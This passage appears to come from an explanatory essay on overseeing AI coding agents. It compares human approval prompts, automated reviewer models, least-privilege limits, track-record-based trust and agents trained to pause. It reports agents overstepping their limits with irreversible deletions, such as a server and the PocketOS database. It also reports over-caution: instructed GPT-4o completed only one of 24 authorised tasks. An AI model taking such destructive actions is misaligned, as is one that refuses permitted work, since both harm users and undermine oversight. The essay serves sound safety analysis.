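The objection is that a person who catches only about one dangerous command in seven is responsible for the outcome but has little control over it. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, warning that repeated requests about trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's regulator added best practices and case studies in May 2026 on issues including automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much.

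### A second model reviews each action

Anthropic and OpenAI both use automated review in their coding agents. A model doesn't tire and costs little per action, so it can check thousands of calls that no person would read. If an automated reviewer caught 83% of unwanted actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test on real cases of overreach, it would save $41.50 on the server deletion. If it caught only 19%, as auto mode did with ambiguous requests, it would still save $9.50, more than a person who caught 13.6% would save.

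Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that the reviewer should be separate from the agent and answer a narrow question. They built a software layer that runs before each tool call. It uses fixed rules to find missing inputs, tries to confirm the current state of the system, and uses a separate model to judge whether the user has authorised the action.

The researchers tested this with seven models on 120 simulated hazardous tasks, where the agent should pause, and 24 tasks where the user had clearly authorised the action. Without the layer, the models held back in 51% to 80% of the hazardous tasks. With it, they held back in 88% to 91% and completed 75% to 92% of the authorised tasks. The results are encouraging, but another model generated the tasks from only 24 hand-written examples, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

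A reviewing model can still lack the facts it needs to judge a vague request. It may also share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both come from the same company.

### Limits that don't rely on good behaviour

Another approach is to limit an agent as if its behavior were unpredictable. Singapore's framework recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework Practical Guidance for Market Entry* describes the standard as giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and lists factors that affect risk, including how reversible the actions are and how much error the work can tolerate. OpenAI likewise compares the limits it wants on agents to the principle of least privilege.

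The theorems by Bellot and colleagues support this approach because they show that an agent's past behaviour may rule out little about what it will do once its surroundings change. A limit the agent can't get around, such as having no credential for the server, makes *p* irrelevant.

But the user still has to predict which access could be dangerous, which Crane failed to do with his token. Limits also hinder the agent's everyday work, whether or not it would have misbehaved, as the lower success rates in Davidovich and colleagues' tests showed. Some jobs, such as repairing a live database, require dangerous access.

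### More freedom after a record of good work

Many users already give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Similarly, OpenAI gives a new model limited access first and pauses if something goes wrong.

Unlike fixed limits, this approach takes the agent's track record into account. Every task an agent does well makes a high value of *p* less likely, and at some point the burden of the prompts outweighs their benefit. An overseer who never updated would bear that burden forever, however well the agent behaved.

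The larger the possible loss, the longer the record must be. With a detection rate of 13.6% and prompts that cost $0.50, asking about an action that could lose $10,000 costs more than it saves when *p* is below about 1 in 2,700. To be 95% confident that *p* is that low, a user would need to see about 8,100 such actions in a row without an unwanted one. For a possible loss of $1,000, about 800 would be enough. A record can therefore soon justify skipping prompts for frequent actions with small possible losses, but few users will ever see 8,100 instances of an action like deleting a set of branches on a server.

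These figures also assume that the actions are independent and that conditions stay the same. A model update, a new project or a longer session can make the old record misleading, as the move to a larger inbox did for Summer Yue. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore Agentic AI Framework* reports that Singapore's regulator also worries that users may over-trust systems that have been reliable in the past. An agent with a clean record may also have made mistakes that nobody noticed.

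### Training agents to pause

The agent itself could stop before taking an action that nobody can undo. OpenAI added principles on this to the Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), which mention no change to them in the summary of the August 2026 revision. OpenAI wants models to minimize side effects, prefer reversible methods, and, if the instructions may be mistaken, ask before taking an action with serious consequences.

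One example in the Model Spec resembles Yue's case. A user asks the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The Model Spec recommends that the agent offer to show a list before unsubscribing from anything, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Besides asking a question, the agent proposes a method that would make a mistake much less harmful.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives broader guidance, setting out the values and priorities Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It lists being "broadly safe" first, which includes not undermining appropriate ways for people to oversee AI. An agent with that priority should not work around an approval step, but the priority doesn't settle when the agent should pause to ask for approval where no such step exists.

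An agent is well placed to notice a problem because it has files and tool outputs that a separate reviewer may not receive. It can also ask a precise question as soon as a doubt arises, even in situations that no rule covers. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents pause too rarely because developers reward them for finishing tasks. They cite earlier research which found that tests of web agents gave a score of zero both for declining to act and for leaking a user's credit card details. Changing how such tests are scored would be an easy improvement.

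But this safeguard relies on the judgement of the model that may be making the mistake. In the AGENTABSTAIN tests, models held back in only 59% of the tasks where they should have. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

Telling a model to be careful can also stop it from doing authorised work. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave GPT-4o written instructions on when to pause, it held back in 83% of hazardous tasks, up from 53%, but completed only one of 24 authorised tasks, down from 19. The same instructions slightly improved GPT-5.4-mini on both measures. The experiment tested instructions rather than training, but it shows how easily a model can learn to stop at the wrong times.

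Some critics object to giving Claude discretion. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* argues that society trusts professionals to use their judgement partly because somebody can revoke their licence or hold them liable, and that Claude gets similar discretion without that accountability. The argument is stronger for irreversible actions, since correcting the model afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

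### How the recommendations fit together

Most of these measures can work together because they apply at different times. Before a task, the user can remove access that the agent doesn't need and set up a way to undo mistakes, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion. During the task, an automated reviewer can check the remaining actions, and a person can decide on the few that could cause large, permanent losses.

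OpenAI suggests connecting a user's approval to enforceable limits by having the agent and user record the agreed scope of the work in a structured form, with fields for the allowed tools, restrictions on those tools, the maximum cost and the end time. Every scope must have an end time, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. If the agent passes work to other agents, the same scope applies to them.

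For "clean up old branches", the record might allow deletions only on the user's machine, exclude any branch whose name begins with "release/", and expire after ten minutes. The user would approve the record once, before seeing dozens of harmless commands. If the harness stored and enforced the record, compaction couldn't remove it. The agent would still need judgement within those limits, for example to ask before deleting a branch that contains the only copy of someone's work.

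### Where they conflict

Human approval works less well when an agent asks about every small doubt, because the user may become too tired to notice the important question. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. Those aims conflict when the missing detail is which branches to delete.

Automated review can also weaken human approval. If a model removes the obvious problems first, the person sees fewer problems and has less reason to stay alert, and those that remain are harder to catch. People might also assume that anything the software sent through is fairly safe, as Yan's participants with standing rules may have done. So two checks that each catch most problems may not catch nearly all of them together.

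The sharpest disagreement is over whether to keep an agent's limits fixed or loosen them as it builds a good record. People who think the record can't be used to predict behaviour in the next environment will keep the limits however long the record gets, while those who trust it will see the limits as increasingly wasteful. The size of the possible loss settles some cases. A few hundred good runs can justify skipping approval prompts where mistakes would do little harm, but not giving the agent control of the only copy of a database.

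Limits also make the record less informative. An agent that has never had access to the server can't show that it would leave the server's branches alone. But the harness can log the actions it blocks, and if the agent keeps trying to delete those branches, its user has a good reason to keep the limit.
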